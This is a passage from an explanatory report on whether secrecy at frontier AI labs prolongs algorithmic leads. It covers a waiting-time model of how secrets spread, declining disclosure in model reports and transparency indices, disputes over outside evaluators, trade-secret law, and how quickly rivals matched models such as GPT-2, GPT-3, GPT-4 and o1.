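# Does secrecy at frontier AI labs lengthen algorithmic leads?

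## What is an algorithmic lead, and how does it come to an end?

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Through most of the 2010s, researchers at such companies presented their work at conferences and sometimes released the code. Since about 2020 the leading labs have disclosed less and less, and the report on a new model now usually omits its architecture, training data and training details. A rival that does not know how a lab built its model ought to need longer to match it. It is hard to establish whether rivals do need longer, because a lab can be ahead for several reasons unrelated to secrecy.

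### Insights, leads and other advantages

Computing power, data and algorithms are the main inputs to a modern AI model. An algorithmic insight is an advance in the algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), a July 2026 study from the research organisation RAND, applies the term to any new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The improvement can come at any stage. A new network architecture changes how a lab trains a model from scratch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of an existing model's answers to train it further. Other insights only make a finished model cheaper or faster to run.

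The RAND definition excludes computing power, raw datasets, public knowledge and weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A better way of cleaning a large collection of text counts as an insight, but the text itself does not. Someone who steals weights can run that model the same day, whereas someone who steals a training method must first build a model with it, but can use the method in every model they build afterwards.

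An algorithmic lead is the time during which one developer has a useful insight that its rivals lack. It begins on the day of discovery, which outsiders rarely know. They can instead measure the imitation lag, the time from a stated starting point, usually public release, until a rival matches the result. The two can differ a good deal because the lag leaves out any months the lab spent ahead before release, and it ends when a rival matches the result by any means, including a different method or more hardware.

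A lab at the top of the rankings may have no algorithmic lead, because labs differ so much in hardware. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. That gap would have remained even if Anthropic had published every method it knew. Money buys chips and researchers, and customers bring in more money, so these advantages can outlast any particular secret.

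### What makes an insight easy or hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard it is to protect, and transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would gain from it.

| Property | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does it take to state the insight? | One person can memorise a short idea |
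| Access | How many employees need it for their work? | Each of them could pass it on |
| Medium | Does it sit in code, documents, weights or people's heads? | Each place calls for a different kind of theft |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | Some techniques leave no visible trace |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models, hardware and tasks? | A portable technique is useful to more rivals |
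| Shelf life | How soon will someone else find it, or something better replace it? | Some insights lose their value in weeks, others in years |

The attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a compact insight. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of the other words, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. The formula fits on one line, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. Google researchers published it in 2017, but if they had kept it secret, an engineer could have dictated it over the phone. Experts at RAND's workshop made a similar point about overheard calls and conversations at parties. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a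 few lines of code" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking for government help against espionage and did not explain the figure.

The other extreme is a complete training pipeline, built for one company's needs, that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much for anyone to memorize. An engineer who leaves can describe the design, but the new employer will probably still need months of work to build it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab's most valuable insights may not be this hard to copy.

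### Withholding the method and hiding the result

A lab can withhold its method, by showing a result or selling a product without saying how it was made, or it can hide the result, so that rivals don't know the advance exists. Nearly all secrecy at frontier labs since 2020 has been of the first kind, because a company can't sell results that it hides.

Announcing a breakthrough helps rivals even if the lab withholds the method. *Information Hazards*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that showing a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to try to build one, and to succeed. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. Once rivals learn of a breakthrough, they know the effort is worthwhile and assign many people to it. A lab that withholds only the method gives rivals this knowledge when it releases the product, which they can also examine.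 A lab that hides the result avoids both problems but forgoes the revenue. As a middle course, a lab can use its best model internally or offer it to a few selected customers.

### Five ways to lose a secret

The simplest way for a lead to end is publication, in a paper or in released code. A researcher can also end it by taking a job with a competitor or talking too freely to friends who work there. Leaks and theft range from a careless upload to a state intelligence operation (RAND's catalogue of methods has 44 entries). Rivals can also study the product, whose answers, speed and price all give clues to its design. The last route is independent rediscovery, in which a rival reaches the same method through its own research, without access to the first lab's work.

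Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs, is a way of studying the product, but it fits the scheme badly. It copies what the other model can do more than how the lab made it, so the gap in capability may shrink while the method stays secret.

When a lab stops publishing, it directly closes one of these five routes. Any effect on the other four is indirect, and people who disagree about whether secrecy works mostly disagree about how quickly those four end a lead.

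### The case for secrecy and the case that it is futile

Much of the argument that secrecy lengthens leads goes back to Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom considers what would happen if developers shared their code and ideas in the final stage of a race to build superintelligent AI. They would then differ only in computing power and data, not in algorithms, so more of them would be close to the front. The leader could not stop for safety work without losing first place. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to design, install and test. Only a developer with a lead of at least six months could add it without being overtaken.

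The same argument implies that secrecy spreads the field out. Bostrom adds that if development were perfectly closed, every developer would have to make all the necessary discoveries alone, so a group's chance of winning would grow more than proportionally with its size. Under openness, the winner would add the last idea to a shared stock, and a group's chance would be roughly proportional to its size.

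Bostrom also gives reasons to expect a modest effect. Copying even a free idea takes time and effort, so the originator has a short effective monopoly even without secrecy. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, so a secretive lab may find it harder to hire the best of them. Anything a lab releases long before the decisive stage will have spread by then. The paper is theoretical and contains no estimate of how many months secrecy might add.

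The best-known statement of the opposite view is a leaked Google memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in the SemiAnalysis newsletter as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified its writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. Sernau claimed that researchers were leaving Google for other companies so regularly that Google should assume its competitors knew everything it knew, and that until it stemmed these departures, "secrecy is a moot point". He separately claimed that cheap outside research was reducing the value of any remaining secrets.

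The memo was one employee's opinion, and SemiAnalysis said it disagreed with the memo when publishing it. The memo's broader forecast, that open-source models would eclipse those of Google and OpenAI unless the companies changed course, has not come true so far. Three years later, Epoch AI found that open models still trailed the frontier by a roughly constant lag. That lag could come from computing power, though, so it does not refute the point about departing staff. Sernau's wording also makes the claim conditional, so secrecy would start to matter again if researchers stopped leaving or left knowing less.

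### A waiting-time model

A little arithmetic shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose each route delivers the secret to a rival at a constant rate r, so that the chance of delivery in any short interval is the same however long the rival has already waited. On its own, such a route takes 1/r months on average, and the chance that it has delivered nothing by month t is e^(−rt). If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them has delivered is the product of five such terms, which is e to the power of −(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅)t. This has the same form as a single route whose rate is the sum of the five. Hence:

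expected wait = 1 / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅)

The numbers below are purely illustrative. Nobody has measured these rates.

| Route | Mean wait if it were the only route | Rate per month | Chance of being first | Chance of being first without publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 3 months | 8/24 | 50% | – |
| Rediscovery | 8 months | 3/24 | 19% | 38% |
| Staff | 12 months | 2/24 | 12.5% | 25% |
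| Study of the product | 12 months | 2/24 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Leaks and theft | 24 months | 1/24 | 6% | 12.5% |

The rates add up to 16/24, so the expected wait is 1.5 months. If the lab stops publishing, the sum falls to 8/24 and the wait doubles to 3.0 months. That gain is smaller than the table might suggest. The fastest remaining route takes eight months by itself, but the expected wait is shorter because several routes run at the same time.

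The rival then has to put the method to use. Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for a new training run, even for a developer that knows exactly what to do. That makes the practical lead 4.5 months with publication and 6 months without it. A lab that published on the day of discovery would still be three months ahead, which fits the short monopoly Bostrom describes.

How much ending publication lengthens a lead depends almost entirely on how fast the other routes are. If each of the other four were three times slower and publication stayed at three months, the expected wait would be 2.25 months with publication and 9 months without it. Ending publication would then add 6.75 months, compared with 1.5 in the earlier case. Sernau in effect argues that the staff route is so fast that the gain is close to zero.

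### What a month is worth

A lead in months can also be expressed as a multiple of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the finding that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. If efficiency grows by a factor g per year, a developer whose methods are L months ahead gets g^(L/12) times as much effective compute from the same hardware. With g equal to 3, the lab in the example raises its advantage from about 1.5 times to about 1.7 times when it ends publication and its lead grows from 4.5 to 6 months.

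*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives the tripling some support. It also found a gain of about threefold a year, based on the falling cost of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. But other estimates vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at only 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six, with results from 1 to 50 depending on the statistical model. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses ten. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracks how fast later developers cut the compute needed to reach a level that others have already reached.

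| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Worth of a 4.5-month lead | Worth of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 3× | The worked example | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.0× | 2.4× |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 2.4× | 3.2× |
| 60× | MIRI | 4.6× | 7.7× |

The formula behind all of these figures assumes that the leader is L months ahead in its methods as a whole. A lab with a single secret has an advantage equal to whatever that secret saves, and this advantage does not grow with time. The yearly rates may also be too high. Ho admits that one of his own papers implicitly treated every lab as having equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false and amounts to assuming that algorithmic leads do not exist. He reports a criticism that, because of this assumption, the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the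 paper estimated.

### Where the model is too simple

The routes are not really independent. If researchers who may no longer publish become more willing to leave, ending publication speeds up the staff route. If the mean wait for that route falls from 12 months to 6, the expected wait without publication falls from 3.0 months to 2.4. Secrecy can also slow rediscovery if every lab stops publishing at once, because rivals rely partly on other people's published results in their own research. If the mean wait for rediscovery doubles to 16 months, the expected wait rises from 3.0 months to 3.7. The rates also change over time, since nobody can study a product before its release, and the number of employees who know a technique usually grows as the lab uses it.

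A lab also has more than one competitor. Suppose four rivals would each learn the secret after three months on average, independently of the others. On average, the first would learn it after about three weeks and the last after a little over six months. The time a lab spends as the only one with a technique is therefore much shorter than its average lead over one particular company.

Some rivals learn the secret but cannot use it. A stolen training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, though its holder might sell it to someone better equipped. Even a rival that can use the method may benefit less from it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with the LSTM, an older network design, at different amounts of training compute. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results,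 the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Both sizes are tiny by commercial standards, and nobody has repeated the comparison at the scale of a frontier model. If the pattern holds at that scale, the labs with the most hardware gain the most from a new architecture, even if they didn't invent it.

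## What have the labs stopped publishing, and why?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it described how it had built the model but withheld the full version. In 2023 it sold access to GPT-4 without disclosing how it had built it. Google and Meta have since also begun to disclose less about how they build their models, though in different ways.

### From GPT-2 to Llama 4

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release the trained model because people might use it maliciously. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper instead. It also withheld the training code and the full dataset, as EFF, a digital rights group, noted at the time. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and after nine months it released the largest, with 1.5 billion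 parameters, along with code and weights.

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is the high point of disclosure in the series. A table in it covers eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gives the number of layers, the width of the network, the batch size and the learning rate for each. The largest has 96 layers. OpenAI trained every version on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model of this kind takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a reader can work out the training compute:

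6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

A rival could therefore estimate the cost of the whole training run before buying any chips. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, and customers used the model through a paid service.

Neither number in that calculation is public for GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that the model is a transformer, that its training data came from public and licensed sources, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback followed the main training. It gave no further details about the architecture, including model size, or about the hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

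The technical part of the report explains how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to a series of small models, where C is training compute, L is the model's final error in predicting text, and c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's error accurately. OpenAI left out the fitted values of a, b and c, and drew the chart with GPT-4's compute set to 1, which hides the real amount. Rivals still learned that cheap experiments could forecast the result of a very expensive run, which makes such a run easier to justify. This is the same kind of help that Bostrom says comes from showing that a bomb is possible.

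Google began publishing less at almost the same time. Its 2022 paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, described the architecture, the mix of training text and the number of chips. A year later, Google wrote in the PaLM 2 report that it was withholding the model's size and architecture. The first Gemini report, in December 2023, gave parameter counts only for the two smallest versions, which Google had designed for phones.

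In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and added more layers of internal review. One researcher there told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

An embargo can delay a rival nearly as long as permanent silence. In the illustrative waiting-time model above, a lab that never publishes keeps its secret for three months on average. If it publishes six months after the discovery, the expected wait is 3(1 − e^(−6/3)), or 2.6 months. The difference is small because the rival has an 86% chance of getting the method by the sixth month anyway. If the routes other than publication are three times slower, the expected wait is 4.4 months with the embargo and 9 months with permanent silence. DeepMind's rule therefore protects its secrets much less than permanent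 silence would if they are hard to get by other routes.

Meta long differed from the other labs by letting anyone download its Llama models. But according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Anyone with the weights can read off the network's size and design but can't read off the training recipe or dataset, so an open-weight model may still have been trained with a secret method. Google published a model card and a technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

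| Model | Size and architecture | Training data | Training compute | Training method | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | Described | No | In outline | After nine months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Described | Yes | Yes | No |
| PaLM (2022) | Yes | Described | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Type of network only | Broad categories | No | Names of stages | No |
| Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Sizes of the two smallest | Broad categories | Type of chip only | In outline | No |
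| Llama 4 (2025) | Yes | Amount and little else | In part | No technical report | Yes |

Of the information labs have stopped publishing, the details in the table's architecture and training method columns bear most directly on algorithmic leads. Much of the rest of the table isn't algorithmic insight. A rival can use a parameter count or compute figure to decide how big a model to build, which can save it some wasted experiments, but it can't learn from those figures how to make a model of that size better.

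### Measuring the decline

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

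These averages are weak evidence about algorithmic secrecy. Nothing in the labs' technical reports matches the pattern they show, in which the industry opened up considerably in the year after GPT-4 and then closed again. Most of the 2024 rise followed a change in procedure. In 2023 researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which the companies used to publish previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Some of this concerned training compute, but several companies earned points by clarifying that they had used no human labour to create training data, or by explaining how they enforced their usage policies.

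In 2025, 30% of companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 55 points to 18. Wan and colleagues also rewrote the questions, keeping only nine unchanged, adding 55 new ones and making several of the others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

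The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the drop from 58.

Only about ten of the 100 questions concern technique, even on a generous count: three on training methods, three on how a company processes its data and four on the model itself. The others cover topics such as water use, whistleblower protection and government contracts. OpenAI therefore ranks above DeepSeek, with 35 points to 32, even though OpenAI scored zero on both model information and training compute, where DeepSeek did comparatively well.

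The scores on those two topics are more useful than the total. Here they are for the best-known developers, with IBM for comparison.

| Company and model | Model information | Compute | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% | 35 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 11% | 41 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 11% | 14 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 46 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 75% | 11% | 26 |
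| Meta, Llama 4 | 75% | 22% | 31 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 75% | 44% | 32 |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 95 |
| Average of all 13 | 38% | 26% | 40.69 |

The compute score has nine questions, so 11% means a single point. Nine of the 13 earned the easiest point, for naming the company that supplied the computing power. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final training run took. The four closed models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic score between 0% and 25% on model information, while the three open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek all score 75%, partly because their developers released the weights.

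Wan and colleagues found that about half of the companies described their stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions. Only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train its model, and it also earned every available point for the data, compute and methods behind the model. Wan and colleagues infer that secrecy is largely a company's own choice, since nothing prevented IBM from being open. But IBM had less to lose than the frontier labs. It put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at about $10 million, a tiny fraction of their budgets, and few rivals would gain much by copying the model.

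Another measure from Stanford covers a longer period and counts models instead of scoring companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models. Of the 95 models from 2025, developers released 80 without their training code and made the code open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Companies released more than 90% of their 2025 models on the list without training code.

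Methods are less secret than the lack of released code suggests, because a developer can explain a technique in a paper without publishing its code, as several Chinese labs do. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most expensive systems. As a result, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, and Stanford HAI believes this understates the real growth.

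Training compute is harder to hide than training methods. Analysts can estimate it from the number and type of chips and how long they ran, or from the parameter count and the amount of training data if the developer has disclosed them. Otherwise, they compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. Outsiders can't estimate a training method this way because it can't be reduced to a single number.

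### Competition, safety and copyright

OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details about GPT-4, the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". The day after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to build the same thing. He expected safety to become a more salient reason as models became more powerful.

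The interview is better known for Sutskever's reply when Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research: "Flat out, we were wrong." His explanation was about open-sourcing very powerful AI. Releasing a dangerous model for anyone to run is a much bigger step than stating how many parameters it has, so an argument against releasing the model does not settle whether to disclose its size.

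Copyright is a possible third motive. AI companies train on huge amounts of text from the internet, much of it probably under copyright, and a list of sources would be useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue. When asked about this, Sutskever said that training data was a form of technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count. He did not reply when asked whether the company could rule out pirated material. Anthropic has since settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues cite such lawsuits as a reason for companies to say little about their data.

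Each motive would lead a lab to hide somewhat different things. Fear of lawsuits explains silence about data sources but not about the number of layers in a model. Fear of misuse could justify withholding a powerful training method, but it also gives a lab reason to tell the public about risks. Only four of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index both tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch, while 12 reported how capable their models were. A company worried about competitors would likely advertise what its models can do and hide how it made them.

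GPT-2 is the best example of caution that had little to do with competition, because OpenAI withheld the model but explained the method. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, lists worries about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It cites the lack of evidence of misuse as one reason for later releasing the larger versions. This history is disputed. OpenAI presented the staged release as its plan from the start, but MIT Technology Review described it as a change of position in May 2019, three months after the company announced it would withhold the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" about the GPT-2 launch in the company's 2025 post on its general approach to safety. Brundage thought the post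 leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

A lab's reason for secrecy affects how much its rivals lose. If a lab fears lawsuits and hides which books and websites it trained on, a competitor with its own web crawler is hardly worse off. But a lab that hides a new training method to protect its market withholds what the competitor would want to know.

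### Evaluators and employees

Stopping publication does little good if other people, such as outside evaluators, can publish the same details. By 2025 five companies in the Transparency Index, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had named the outside parties they hired to assess their models' risks. The problem became more pressing in 2026, when the labs discussed embedded evaluation, in which evaluators work inside the company.

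In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies had privately asked for considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The labs feared that the evaluators' embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

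The second safeguard makes sense because staff can carry secrets between labs. An evaluator who moves between labs could learn in a few months how two or three competitors solved the same problem, which no single employee knows. But an evaluator who has seen only one lab has less to compare it with. Redaction can also hinder evaluation. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this had led to arguments and deletions.

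The labs' positions seem to have shifted during the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms until they knew its models better. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators were free to say when it had made large cuts.

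In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in October 2026. The company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. All three rejected its account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak believed that the complaint concerned communications with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three warned that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals might discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

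Neither side's account shows that a training method was involved, so the case is poor evidence of how well OpenAI guards its algorithms. It may still slow their spread, because employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders, whichever side was right.

### What the law makes public

AI transparency laws mostly require companies to explain how they manage risk, and they let companies conceal their techniques. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois as they stood in September 2025. All four would have required developers to publish their plans for testing advanced models and preventing catastrophes, but would have let them redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets. California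 enacted its bill later that month with an exemption for trade secrets.

In American law a trade secret is, roughly, information that a company treats as secret and that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Hattingh notes that at an AI lab this covers architecture, training data, computing resources, research ideas and even knowledge of what does not work. The fact that a lab has achieved a certain capability, or is trying to, can also qualify. A lab that hides a result altogether may therefore have the same legal protection as one that only withholds the method.

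The bills put some checks on redaction. A developer had to describe and justify its redactions as far as it could without revealing the secret. Under every bill but California's, the state's attorney general could ask for the full text. Michigan and Illinois also required a yearly outside audit. None of the four bills set out a procedure for challenging a redaction. In Hattingh's hypothetical example, a lab invents an efficient new safety test that competitors could copy if they knew its basic premise. The lab could black out its entire description and still comply.

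The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose more about their methods, but mainly to regulators. Developers must keep technical documentation of each model's architecture, parameter count, training methods and compute, and give it on request to the EU's AI Office, which must keep it confidential. The public gets a summary of the training data, which may be more useful to copyright holders than to rival engineers.

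American states might struggle to demand more disclosure later. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted once that promise no longer applied. A lower court went further in 2002 and found that tobacco companies could reasonably expect their ingredients to stay secret even without an explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let them withhold such information. Hattingh worries that broad exemptions in the first AI laws will give the labs grounds to expect similar secrecy.

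## How quickly were withheld methods matched?

If withholding a method kept rivals behind for longer, they should have needed more time to match GPT-4 and o1, whose methods OpenAI withheld, than GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose methods it published. The dates show no such pattern. (OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, which means that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering.)

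The table gives the first match among closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service or not at all, and the first among open-weight models, which people can download. It also includes AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Each lag runs from the day the developer first showed the result.

| Result and date | Method | First closed match | First open-weight match | Standard for "matched" |
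|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | Published | Grover-Mega, May 2019 (3.5 months) | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 (6 months) | Closed: same size. Open: similar prediction error |
| GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | Published | Gopher, December 2020 (7 months) | OPT-175B, May 2022 (23 months) | Closed: better overall. Open: about 2% less accurate on 14 benchmarks |
| AlphaFold 2, 30 November 2020 | Withheld until 15 July 2021 | – | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 (6.5 months) | Accuracy close to AlphaFold 2's but lower |
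| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Withheld | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (9 months) | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (16 months) | Closed: Google's own tests. Open: Epoch AI's comparison |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Withheld | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 (2 months) | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 (4 months) | Closed: DeepSeek's own maths tests. Open: same score thresholds on several benchmarks |
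| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Withheld | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (2 months) | Same score on a combined index |
| GPT-5.4, 2026 | Withheld | – | GLM-5.2, 2026 (3 months) | Same score on a combined index |

The first closed match took a little over five months on average for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose methods were published, and a little under six for GPT-4 and o1, whose methods were withheld. Open-weight matches took an average of 14.5 months for the published methods and 10 for the withheld ones. These averages are weak evidence because each covers only two models, and a different standard for "matched" would change several of the entries by months.

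### Copying GPT-2 and GPT-3

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it expected some researchers to be able to reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and allow time for a debate. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first model of the same size, Grover, which used GPT-2's architecture to write and detect fake news articles. The largest version had 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and trained for two weeks on 256 cores of Google's AI chips. The paper compared only Grover's smaller versions with GPT-2, at the sizes OpenAI had released. Grover predicted news text much better, possibly because it had trained only on news. It therefore matched GPT-2 in size, but nobody had shown that it was as good at writing in general.

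OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that, by August 2019, more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2. That month two master's students at Brown University released their own replication of the full model. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the students had no experience with language models. They adapted the code for Grover, another language model, kept most of its settings and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description, starting with web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. OpenAI's paper contained little about how it had cleaned its data, and the students could not reach its researchers despite several attempts. Their model's prediction error was still similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried.

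The chip company NVIDIA soon went further with a model of 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as GPT-2, described in *MegatronLM*. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, it was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-2. NVIDIA also built on an earlier imitator's work by training partly on the news collection that Zellers and colleagues had assembled for Grover.

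Following the published method did not guarantee the same result. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also built a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, he admitted that it was identical in most technical details but performed significantly worse. He decided not to release it after talking to other researchers. The Grover team and Hugging Face also held back large models for a time. The six-month wait for an open-weight copy of GPT-2 was therefore partly due to developers choosing not to release their models. OpenAI conceded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that "security through obscurity" could no longer work, because it had already described the model and released a smaller one.

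GPT-3 has the longest open-weight lag in the table, even though its method was also public. The main study of its spread is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022). DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, took 23 months. Cottier counted a model as equally good if its scores were within 2% of GPT-3's, a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary and OPT-175B only just met. Researchers also had to apply to Meta for the weights. On 15 November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no clearly better model that anyone could download immediately.

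Computing power explains much of that delay. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on the final training run and $49 million on the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts. The estimates for Meta are $1.7 million and $6 million. Much of the saving came from better chips, so an imitator could greatly reduce its costs by waiting.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but Cottier thinks that before GPT-3 they had not realised how useful such models were or how predictably making them larger improved them. They could have learned most of this from GPT-3's results alone.

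### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

AlphaFold 2 comes closer to a controlled test, because DeepMind showed the result before it published the method. The program predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. Every two years they hold a blind contest, CASP, on proteins whose structures have been measured but not yet published. On 30 November 2020 the organisers announced that AlphaFold 2 had won by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest's conference that week but gave too little detail for anyone to rebuild the program.

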